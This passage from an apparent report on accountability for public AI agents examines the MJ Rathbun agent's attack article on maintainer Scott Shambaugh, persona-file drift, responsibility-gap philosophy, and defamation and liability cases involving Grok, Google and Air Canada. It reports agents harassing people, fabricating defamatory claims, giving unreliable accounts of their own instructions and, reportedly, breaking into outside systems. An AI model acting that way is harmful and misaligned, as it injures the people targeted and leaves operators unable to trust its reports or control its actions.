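An operator could have sent one short instruction to retaliate and then left the agent alone. Continuous activity is therefore about as likely under $D$ as under $A$, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and the odds barely change. In a similar case in Li's Moltbook data, four accounts commented in rapid succession, too precisely for a human to sustain. Li concluded that one person controlled all four through a script. Regular timing shows that software is doing the posting, but a person may still have decided what it should do.

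Much therefore depends on what the operator and the agent wrote afterwards, and their accounts don't quite match. The operator claims to have answered the agent's reports of criticism only with the line about acting more professionally. In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent wrote that it had received guidance, after the incident, to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". Either the model invented or reworded these instructions, or the operator said more than they admitted in their statement. The agent also claimed in the comment that it had deployed itself, so Shambaugh is right not to trust the comment much.

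It still seems most likely that the agent acted autonomously, because an operator who cared enough to order the attack would probably not have let the agent apologise soon afterwards. But the gap between 75% and 20% is a judgement, and someone who trusted the operator less could reasonably put the two probabilities much closer together.

### Who wrote the persona file?

If the agent did act alone, the operator may have written a combative file, or the agent may have made the file combative by editing it. In this report's terms, the first would be an edit and the second drift. Shambaugh doesn't divide his 75% between the two. He suspects that the operator supplied several lines and the agent changed or added others.

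The mistakes in "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" look like a person's, and the operator has an incentive to play down their part. But the agent may have written some of the file. The standard template includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and many of the lines read like AI writing. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed, and recalls that the agent spent time on Moltbook early on.

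Shambaugh noticed that the operator's statement has curly apostrophes while the agent's posts have straight ones, and inferred that the operator wrote the statement in a word processor. In his copy of the persona file, nearly all the apostrophes are straight, but those in the "Don't stand down" entry are curly. That entry may therefore have come from a different source than the surrounding text, quite possibly a person. This is only a hint, because models also produce curly apostrophes and copying can change them.

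Lines that read like AI writing don't prove drift either. The operator may have chosen the change and had the model write it, using something like the rewriting prompt in OpenClaw's personality guide.

There was also little time for gradual change, since the GitHub account was eleven days old when the article appeared, though a single bad edit could be made in seconds. Moltbook may have influenced the agent, but studies of the site found little sign that agents there changed in response to votes or comments. In a last post about its configuration, the agent wrote of the persona file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." The model could not determine which was true without a record of the edits.

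### The missing records

Shambaugh had asked for the history of SOUL.md before the operator came forward. The operator supplied one version, which matches the copy the agent posted except that the agent's lacks the last few lines. Both copies date from days after the article, so they don't prove what the file contained on February 11. These records would have settled most of the dispute:

| Question | Record that would answer it | Who might have it |
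|---|---|---|
| Did the operator order or approve the article? | All messages between operator and agent on February 10 and 11 | The operator, and partly the model providers |
| Did a model write it? | The model calls and tool calls from those hours | The operator, and partly the model providers |
| Who wrote "Don't stand down"? | Dated versions of SOUL.md, with the session or person behind each edit | The operator |
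| Did Moltbook influence the file? | What the agent had read and saved just before each edit | The operator, and partly Moltbook |

The providers' copies would be the most convincing, because the operator could have altered anything kept on their own machine. But the operator had split the work between several providers, so each would have only part of the record.

Truth Terminal has a similar gap, because outsiders can't tell how much of its public persona was Ayrey's doing without seeing the drafts he rejected as well as the ones he posted. Ayrey at least knows what he approved, and reviewing posts before publication, as he did, would probably have stopped MJ Rathbun's article about Shambaugh. But this kind of review takes a lot of an operator's time, and MJ Rathbun's operator had set up a blog to avoid being consulted.

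The operator shut the agent down at Shambaugh's request. Shambaugh also asked GitHub to keep the account so its public actions would stay on record. The operator decides whether to release the private messages and any older versions of the persona file, if they still exist.

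## Whether anyone can say the agent did it alone

MJ Rathbun's operator denied ordering the article about Scott Shambaugh or reading it before it appeared. Suppose that both denials are true. The operator could then argue:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they controlled the act that caused it or foresaw that act.
2. I neither directed nor foresaw what the agent did.
3. So I am not to blame.

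The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of the premises.

### The operator's excuse

The first premise is too lenient. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting didn't foresee the collision, but we blame the driver because they should have. Adding "or could reasonably have foreseen it" fixes the premise, but the second premise must then be that the operator couldn't reasonably have foreseen the act, which is a much stronger claim.

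Whether that claim is true depends on how we describe the act. Hardly anyone could have predicted an attack on one particular Matplotlib maintainer, but it was much easier to predict that an agent with a blog, a combative persona file and orders to handle criticism itself would eventually be unpleasant to someone. Foreseeing the kind of harm is normally enough for blame, just as the owner of a dog that bites can be blamed without knowing whom it will bite.

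The operator also has more control than it seems. Shapira and colleagues found that their OpenClaw agents very rarely used their scheduling tools to pursue a goal by themselves. The agents usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Scheduled tasks often failed during the study, which may explain part of this, but the researchers saw the same pattern after fixing their set-up. The study covered only six agents over two weeks, so it is modest evidence that when an agent acts alone for days, it does so because someone arranged it.

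The excuse also covers only the moment of the act, and the operator makes choices before and after it. One is to run an agent that can rewrite its own persona and post in public without review. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar point about a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon, and about a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. In such cases, the person is blamed partly for deploying something unpredictable, so its unpredictability can't excuse them.

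An operator who ignores complaints about an agent, or leaves it running after it has caused harm, has chosen to accept a known risk. The operator may honestly say they didn't foresee the first attack, but they can't say that about a second one.

Some operators give up control for generous reasons. Underwood observes that people on Bluesky often don't want to see themselves as Prospero, the magician who controls events in *The Tempest*, and would like to give their creations a chance at self-determination. That may be a good reason to let an agent develop, but the operator is still responsible for what it does.

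Sometimes an operator can reasonably say the agent did it alone. The operator of Paul, the agent that stopped speaking as its persona, had no obvious way of knowing that the software left the persona out when a session resumed. If Paul had insulted someone the first time this happened, it would be hard to blame the operator.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that there are cases in which the excuse works for everyone involved. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave this problem its name. His argument, in outline, is:

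1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible. If it explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, in response to its surroundings, so its maker can't specify in advance what it will do.
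4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast, has more information than its operator or does a job for which no human expert is available.
5. So, for some of its actions, neither the maker nor the operator has enough control to be responsible.
6. Society is unwilling to do without such machines, so it has to deal with the gap.

One of his examples is a robot pet that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer didn't program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

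*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to today's agents. The developer can't predict what the agent will do. The user who wrote the prompt can't either, because the agent may depart from the prompt through misalignment, error or instructions planted by a third party.

Several of the premises fit a public persona badly. Matthias contrasts neural networks, whose contents nobody can read, with older systems that store their rules as explicit symbols, which people can inspect and correct at any time. A persistent agent combines features of both, because nobody can read the language model's weights as rules, but what changes during use is text that the operator can read and correct. The operator still can't be certain how the model will respond to a given line, and this argument doesn't apply to an agent like Truth Terminal, whose persona is largely in the weights.

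The premise about supervision is also weaker here. Matthias had in mind a machine that diagnoses cancer in areas without a pathologist, but Andy Ayrey was able to review Truth Terminal's posts, and many operators could do the same if they ran fewer agents or let them post less. Giving up automated diagnosis or planetary exploration would be a serious loss, but few people would suffer if a social media persona had to wait for approval.

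The step to the fifth premise has a more general problem, which is that we often blame people on the basis of statistical knowledge. Someone who speeds past a school knows only that a child might step out, not that one will. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors. But Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers. For a public agent, the comparable decision is to put it online, which is fully under the operator's control.

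### Many hands, and the main replies

Even if each person had some control, it may be hard to say who is responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that it arose in bureaucracies and companies long before machines could learn. A developer might train a model that flatters people too readily, a framework author might invite it to edit its persona, and an operator might never read the invitation. Strangers then supply the remarks that the agent saves. Each of these people can truthfully say that the result also depended on the others.

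In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts writers on the responsibility gap by whether they deny that it exists, accept it without much concern, or accept it and worry. Simpson and Müller are in the second group. They argue that bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took proper care, and that society accepts this if the risk is as low as technology allows and no individual bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what proper care means for AI, so this argument assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

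Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome. As the title suggests, he is concerned with tragic choices, and an operator who finds it tedious to read a blog isn't facing one.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), denies the gap and says the problem is that too many people are responsible. On his view, you are answerable for a harm if you caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if you did nothing wrong. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over and kills a child. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the family an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he took care and it wasn't enough.

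Many of the people who build and use an AI system meet both conditions, however small their contribution. This creates a dilemma, because nobody can question all of them and it seems unjust to pick a few. But Kiener also allows that people with more responsibility may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. This seems to weaken the objection to picking a few. For most public agents, it is reasonable to start with the operator, who controls the files and can stop the agent.

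A defender of the gap can reply that people can be answerable without being to blame, so there may still be no one to blame. Kiener responds that if everyone properly answers for their part, it is unclear why we would need blame unless the answers reveal a fault. This is less convincing when an operator can explain, apologise and start a similar agent the following week. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can always avoid blame have less reason to take care.

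### Blame, explanation and repair

Much of this dispute comes from using "responsible" to mean several things. People are *blameworthy* if they did wrong, had enough control and foresight, and have no good excuse. They are *obliged to explain* if those affected can reasonably demand an account of what they did and why. They are *obliged to repair* if they must put things right, for example by correcting a post, restoring a persona or paying compensation.

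Blame for an agent's action, the duty to explain it, and the duty to repair the harm can fall on different people. Suppose a framework update accidentally removes the rule that an agent must ask before posting. A careful operator installs it, and the agent publishes a post falsely accusing a local shopkeeper of theft. The framework author may be to blame for releasing the update without testing it. The operator did nothing wrong but owes the shopkeeper an explanation, because the accusation came from the operator's account. The operator also has to delete the post and publish a correction, while the author has to fix the software.

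| Party | To blame if they | Should explain | Can help repair by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Set no sensible limits or ignored warnings | Their instructions, their settings and what they did after complaints | Correcting posts and files, apologising, stopping the agent |
| Model developer | Concealed a dangerous tendency they knew about | Known tendencies and recent changes to the model | Retraining the model, warning operators |
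| Framework author | Shipped risky defaults without a clear warning | What the defaults do and what an update changed | Fixing the defaults, alerting users |
| Platform | Ignored credible reports of harm | What they knew and when they acted | Removing posts, showing corrections to readers |
| User who provokes the agent | Meant to cause harm or didn't care | What they sent to the agent and why | Apologising, withdrawing the material |

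When one company fills nearly all of these roles except the user's, as xAI does with Grok, it has almost nobody else to refer the question to.

Users who deliberately provoke an agent often have the clearest intent of anyone involved. The people who got Grok to accuse Elon Musk of crimes wrote the accusations themselves. But the users' blame doesn't reduce the operator's, because two people can both be fully responsible for the same harm. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people join in.

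In practice, people seem to treat blame somewhat like a fixed amount to be divided. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that participants gave the human user lower ratings when the story included a developer, though the drop was significant only when the AI had a medium degree of agency. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. An operator who points to the model developer may therefore receive less blame, whether or not the argument is sound.

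Provoking an agent isn't always wrong. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, researchers were recruited to try to break the agents on a private server. Getting a public agent to insult you may be harmless too. It is worse to make it harass a third person, or to plant a note that will affect its replies to strangers. A user who is only rude to a bot may not know that it will save the remark, and so is much less to blame.

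### Whether the agent itself can answer

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that sanctions against an agent, such as followers leaving or the platform suspending its account, can't work because the agent is an assembly of replaceable parts. Such sanctions might otherwise seem fair if the agent really did act alone.

Reputation works as a feedback loop. People observe how someone behaves and treat them accordingly, which gives that person a reason to behave well. Hu and colleagues cite a result by Nowak and Sigmund, in which cooperation based on reputation can last only if

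$$q > \frac{c}{b},$$

where $q$ is the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, $c$ is the cost of helping and $b$ is the benefit to the one who receives help. If helping costs 1 and is worth 4, people need to know each other's reputations more than a quarter of the time. A record attached to an account is useful for this only if it describes the agent now behind the name.

Hu and colleagues say that sanctioning the agent itself often won't work. An operator can swap the model or the persona file and keep the account's good name, or abandon a bad name and easily start again. Copies of the agent can also run elsewhere. Punishment doesn't change the model's weights either. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into the agent's context that it has been punished. The agent may produce remorseful text, but it retains nothing from the punishment after the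 context resets.

They conclude that punishing an agent achieves none of the usual aims. Punishment can't deter a system that carries no expectations from one session to the next, or make it suffer as it deserves if it can't suffer. Removing one copy doesn't stop another from running, and the operator does any reforming. They cite a survey of 3,559 people in which participants wanted to punish AI systems even though they recognised that this would neither deter the systems nor achieve retribution.

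The point about memory is overstated for persistent agents. Such an agent could save a note about its suspension and read it before every later post, which might improve its behaviour. But the operator can delete the note, so the sanction's effect lasts only as long as the operator chooses to keep it.

The best reply is that a sanction can work without hurting the agent, as long as there are assets to take. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, so a victim wouldn't have to work out which copy of which model had acted. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) compares this to the invention of the corporation, which made it possible to pursue a registered name and identifiable assets.

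*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents to ships under maritime law. A court can arrest a ship whose owners are out of reach and sell it to pay a claim, and nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious. A court might similarly seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

Seizing software would achieve little if other copies exist, but money can't be copied. Truth Terminal's cryptocurrency could in principle have compensated a victim, whereas MJ Rathbun had no known funds. Hu and colleagues welcome the A-corp as a complement to their own view, but note that it restructures liability rather than making the agent itself accountable through its reputation. They are right, though the distinction may not matter to someone who has lost money.

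In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that non-human legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. However much money it had, an A-corp would still need such an officeholder to explain why nobody had stopped the agent.

The hardest case is an agent with no living operator. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Hu and colleagues expect more agents to move in this direction. The advice to hold the operator accountable would fail for such an agent, but that doesn't excuse a living operator who can still switch theirs off. Somebody also has to decide to build an agent that can outlast them, and they can be to blame for that decision even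 if nobody is left to answer for it later.

### A thousand small pushes

Suppose a running club sets up a public agent to give training advice, with a persona file that calls it encouraging and careful. Over four months, 1,000 runners each ask it to push them a little harder. The agent saves these requests, and its nightly summaries make its advice to everyone slightly tougher. It eventually tells a beginner with a sore shin to keep running, and she gets a stress fracture.

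To put invented numbers on this, say that the agent's toughness starts at 10 on a scale of 100, that each request adds 0.05 and that its advice becomes dangerous above 50. After 1,000 requests, its toughness is

$$10 + 1000 \times 0.05 = 60.$$

Without any one of the runners it would have been 59.95, so each of them can truthfully say that they made no difference.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) analyses a smaller case of this kind, with two factories that each hold 20 kg of a pollutant. It uses a common definition, under which someone is responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it. If either factory's pollutant is enough to break the limit, neither factory can prevent a breach alone, so neither counts as responsible, even when only one of them releases its pollutant. This suggests that the definition excuses people too easily.

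By this definition, none of the runners is responsible either. But the club is, because it could have prevented the injury whatever the runners did, for example by capping the agent's toughness or restoring the original persona every month. So the gap exists only if we leave out the club, which operates the agent.

Kiener's view might also make all 1,000 runners answerable, since he assumes that everyone who uses AI has some obligation to guard against its normal risks. That seems a lot to ask of people who can't see the agent's memory. If they do owe an answer, "I asked it to push me harder" would be enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention pollution as a case where it makes little sense to hold individuals liable for their share, though others may still blame or shame them. The runners have a better excuse than polluters, who usually know that emissions add up.

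The club is to blame if nobody looked at the agent's advice for four months. If the club checked every week and the software turned hundreds of harmless notes into one dangerous rule overnight, the club may have done nothing wrong. Either way, it owes the beginner an explanation and should correct the agent and offer to help with her costs. In the second case, the framework author would also have to explain how the summaries work. The last runner to write before the change might look like the culprit, although that message was no worse than the others.

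The answer for users changes if some of them intend the result. Suppose 780 sincere requests have brought the toughness to 49, and forty friends then agree to make the agent reckless as a joke. Their messages add only 2 points, but the friends are to blame for the injury in a way that the 780 runners are not, because they knew the messages would add up and wanted them to.

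## Who is liable in law

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because courts treat AI systems as things and not as persons. Someone harmed by an agent's post has to sue a person or a company, and gradual change in the persona affects each kind of claim differently:

| Route | What the victim must prove | How gradual change matters |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false and damaging statement of fact about them reached someone else, and the defendant was at fault | Perhaps nobody knew of the statement or intended it |
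| Negligence | The defendant owed them care, was careless, and so caused a foreseeable harm | Harm gets easier to foresee as warnings build up |
| Product liability | A product was defective and caused harm of a kind the law covers | The defect may have appeared after the sale |
| Answering for someone else | The wrongdoer was the defendant's employee or agent and was doing their job | An AI system is legally neither, so the operator's own fault usually matters |

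These are outlines, and the details vary from country to country and between US states.

### Whether the operator can blame the agent

Air Canada tried this defence in a small-claims case in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and asked the airline to refund the difference from the bereavement fare.

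In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

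To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt still had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found all of this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also based the duty of care on the relationship between a company and its customer, and most people who read a public agent's posts have never paid its operator anything.

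Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers assumed that such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline. An operator who has a persona file's history but won't produce it could face the same assumption.

The most important American ruling comes from a suit Amazon brought against Perplexity AI, which makes a browser with a built-in agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon sued to keep the Assistant off its site, relying mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking statute. On August 4, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated a preliminary order against Perplexity. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's central finding: "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person". On the facts before it, the court found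 that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

The judges added that they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims such as defamation and negligence). They also relied on the fact that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). It needed direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers.

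A persistent agent that wakes on a schedule may have no user when it acts, so the person closest to its actions is the operator who set the schedule. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt, contrasts the Perplexity case with that of Robert Morris, who released a self-spreading program in 1988 and was guilty under the CFAA because no other person was involved. An agent left running alone looks more like Morris's program than like a shopping assistant. But the statute requires intentional access. According to Masnick, when agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, the general view was that the companies had probably not violated the CFAA, partly because no human had decided to break in.

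Treating an AI agent as a tool can make it harder for its victims to hold anyone liable. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If MJ Rathbun had been a human assistant, Scott Shambaugh would have needed to show only that the assistant wronged him while doing the job, but because it was software, he would have to show that the operator was at fault. The employer rule still applies to employees who run an agent. It can cover acts the employer had forbidden, so xAI would not necessarily escape liability by calling the May 2025 change to Grok's prompt unauthorised.

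Some writers compare AI systems to animals rather than tools. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) considers both comparisons and finds the tool view more defensible. In many places, the owner of a dog known to be dangerous is liable for its next bite without further proof of carelessness. This is only an analogy at present, but a similar rule would suit agents that change gradually, since liability would depend on what the operator had already seen the agent do.

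### Defamation and the state of mind of a company

Insults and opinions are generally not defamatory, so an agent that only becomes ruder creates little legal risk. Much of MJ Rathbun's article, which accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and hypocrisy, would probably count as opinion. An agent that becomes more willing to state invented facts about people is a much greater risk to its operator.

In US defamation law, the fault a victim must prove depends on who the victim is. A private person usually has to show negligence. A public figure has to show actual malice, meaning that the defendant, spiteful or not, knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

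Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made between August and October 2025. They include claims that he had faced accusations of rape, had a criminal record and took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Google doesn't contend that any of them are true. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, so the ruling doesn't mean that Google defamed Starbuck.

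Google argued that Starbuck hadn't shown who received the statements. He replied by citing output from Google's own AI, according to which it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was relying on an AI he called unreliable. Adams let the claim stand for now, but it is weak evidence for the same reason that Grok's explanations of its own failures are. Server logs would be much better evidence of who received the statements.

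Proving actual malice is harder, because Starbuck must eventually show that the people at Google responsible for the statements had the required state of mind, and no employee wrote them. He argues that he had warned the company. He complained publicly about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, in December 2023 and February 2024, and wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The earliest of the 22 statements is from August 14. Adams hadn't seen the letters, but thought it possible that they identified the same falsehoods, reached the right people and led to no correction.

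OpenAI won a similar case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in Georgia in May 2025. Adams points out that the court in that case had evidence about the warnings users saw, but no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. Starbuck's case did not yet have evidence about which warnings users had seen, so Adams declined to consider the warnings.

For an agent that changes slowly, the date of the first warning may therefore matter more than the date of the first change. Before the warning, the operator can plausibly say that nobody knew about the problem, but doing nothing afterwards starts to look reckless. Refusing to retract a false statement can also support a finding of actual malice. Earlier warnings may still count after the operator switches to a new model. Adams wouldn't disregard the complaints about Bard, because Google had combined it with Gemini and the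 two "may share a defamatory design". But a warning has to be about the relevant problem, and an operator who hears that an agent is rude doesn't thereby know that it invents criminal convictions.

### Two German orders

In August 2025, Grok told a German user in a public reply on X that Campact, a campaigning association, got a large share of its money from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money. The Hamburg regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) ordered xAI not to repeat the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It held that xAI was responsible as operator of the @grok account and had made the statements its own by presenting them there.

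AI authorship did not change the outcome. The court thought readers would give Grok's claims special weight because Grok described them as based on facts. xAI had a chance to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the court accepted jurisdiction because the post was in German and addressed German users. An operator abroad could therefore be sued in Germany over an agent that replies to German users in German.

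On May 28, 2026, another regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had linked a publishing house to subscription scams. Google argued that it was only passing on other people's information and so had to act only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law has long applied this kind of indirect liability to search engines. The Munich court instead held Google directly liable. It treated the summaries as Google's own content, so EU law's protection for services hosting other people's material did not apply.

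PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons for denying the privilege: the summaries were in the AI's own words, they made claims found in no source, and victims would otherwise have had no remedy. Google also argued that there was no risk of repetition because machine learning had since changed the text. The court still granted most of the order, which suggests that an operator can't end a case like this just by saying that its agent no longer makes such claims.

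Both rulings are preliminary orders that require the companies to stop, and neither awards damages. German law doesn't require fault for such an order, so it doesn't matter whether an operator wrote the sentence or the agent produced it after months of drift. Campact would have had to show fault to get damages.

### Negligence and the cost of checking

Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have foreseen and done. A well-known American test, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, treats someone as careless if they skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

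$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it and $L$ is the size of the loss.

Suppose that reading an agent's posts each week takes $25 worth of the operator's time, and that a seriously harmful post would cost somebody $10,000. If the chance of such a post is 1 in 1,000 each week, the expected loss is $10, which is less than the cost of checking, so skipping the check isn't careless by this test. If the persona grows more aggressive and the chance rises to 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100, and skipping the check is careless. Courts rarely calculate like this, but the same lack of supervision can become negligent as the agent changes.

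An operator can't avoid liability by not monitoring its agent, because courts also consider what a reasonable operator would have noticed. A victim could use a baseline in court to show that the change was visible for weeks before the harm, while a careful operator could use it to show that the agent passed every check until the day before.

The victim also has to prove that the carelessness caused the harm. If the original persona would have made the same false statement, failing to correct the drift didn't cause the harm, although putting the agent online might still have been careless. US courts also often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. Negligence fits the case of the beginner with the stress fracture better than that of someone whose reputation has suffered.

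### Product liability and the new EU directive

Product liability targets manufacturers. In the US, the victim generally has to show a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, its founders and Google after her son's death. The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement from her side, reports that the judge rejected almost all the motions to dismiss. The judge allowed product claims about defects in the app, but not about the ideas or expression in it. That distinction is hard to apply to a public persona, because its design and expression are difficult to separate.

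The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, whether it runs on the user's device or online. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover earlier products. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

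Under the directive, courts judging a product's safety must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm this behaviour causes. If continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the product counts as newly on the market from the date of the change, which restarts the usual ten-year limit on claims.

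Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It now loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A company that sells an agent and keeps updating it would therefore find it hard to argue that the agent was fine on the day of sale. If a claim is plausible, courts can also order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.

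But the directive won't help most people whom an agent defames, because it doesn't cover harm to reputation. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim, which would also have ruled out Campact. The injured runner's case fits the directive better, but a defendant could argue that bad training advice is information, which is not a product according to the preamble.

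Free and open-source software is also exempt if its authors develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. This may protect the author of a free framework, but not a company that builds the framework into a paid service. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Section 230 and text that an AI writes

Section 230 is a US law from 1996 that prevents courts from treating an online service, or one of its users, as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason people rarely win lawsuits against social networks over users' posts. It doesn't protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. It is an open question whether the law covers text that an AI writes.

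The argument for immunity under Section 230 is that a model works from other people's writing and responds to a user's request, while the company running it chooses none of the words. Search engines have relied on the same law for the extracts they display. The argument against is that a model composes new sentences and sometimes makes claims that appear in no source. In a 2008 case about a flat-sharing website, the Ninth Circuit held that a service loses protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. An invented criminal conviction seems to meet that test, so the argument against immunity is stronger for fabricated claims.

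The case for holding a company liable for what its agent says is weaker when the agent only repeats what it finds. In August 2026, Grok accused Elon Musk of crimes in words that users had put in their own profiles. xAI could argue that those users provided the information, much as if they had posted it themselves. Many cases will fall between repetition and original statements, because agents paraphrase.

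Starbuck's case hasn't tested the question yet. Google didn't raise Section 230 in its motion and assumed, for that motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory. Lawsuits over Grok's sexualised images may test it sooner. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, argues that anything Grok generates is "xAI's own creation", according to *Ashley St. Clair Elon Musk Grok undressing lawsuit* (2026), a copy of a report by The Verge. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects a suit by three Tennessee teenagers to test the law's limits too.

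Section 230 has also become less useful to anyone who can't afford a long case. On August 10, 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit held that it is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Cope (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that a defendant who loses on Section 230 early in a case can't appeal at once. A hobbyist with a good defence might have to settle because they can't pay lawyers for another two years, as a large company can.

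### Lawsuits and regulators' actions over Grok

The image cases show how lawyers try to get around Section 230 by attacking a product's design. St. Clair claims that Grok is "unreasonably dangerous as designed". She also says xAI failed to take images down after she asked publicly and privately, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). A class action filed the same month claims that xAI knew of the danger and chose to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). These allegations rely on knowledge and design, so they don't require proof that anyone at xAI saw a particular image before Grok posted it.

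Victims who use the platform may also have to dispute its terms of service. KQED reports that plaintiffs in a San Jose deepfake case say xAI hasn't shown which sign-up screen each of them saw. One plaintiff created his account in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later versions. Law professor Eric Goldman told KQED that courts are inconsistent on this.

Public authorities can act without waiting for a victim to sue. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked access to some of Grok's posts after Grok insulted President Erdoğan. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over the sexualised images, and Canada's privacy commissioner widened an existing investigation of X to include them. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act. New Mexico's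 lawsuit of December 2026 names Musk personally.

The British and European investigations concern whether X assessed and reduced the risks to its users. X's duty to do so continues after release, so the regulators don't have to identify when a persona changed or which employee changed it. But any fines go to the state, not to the victims. The laws involved are also aimed at online services and are of little use against one person running one agent.

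### The preference for lawsuits over rules

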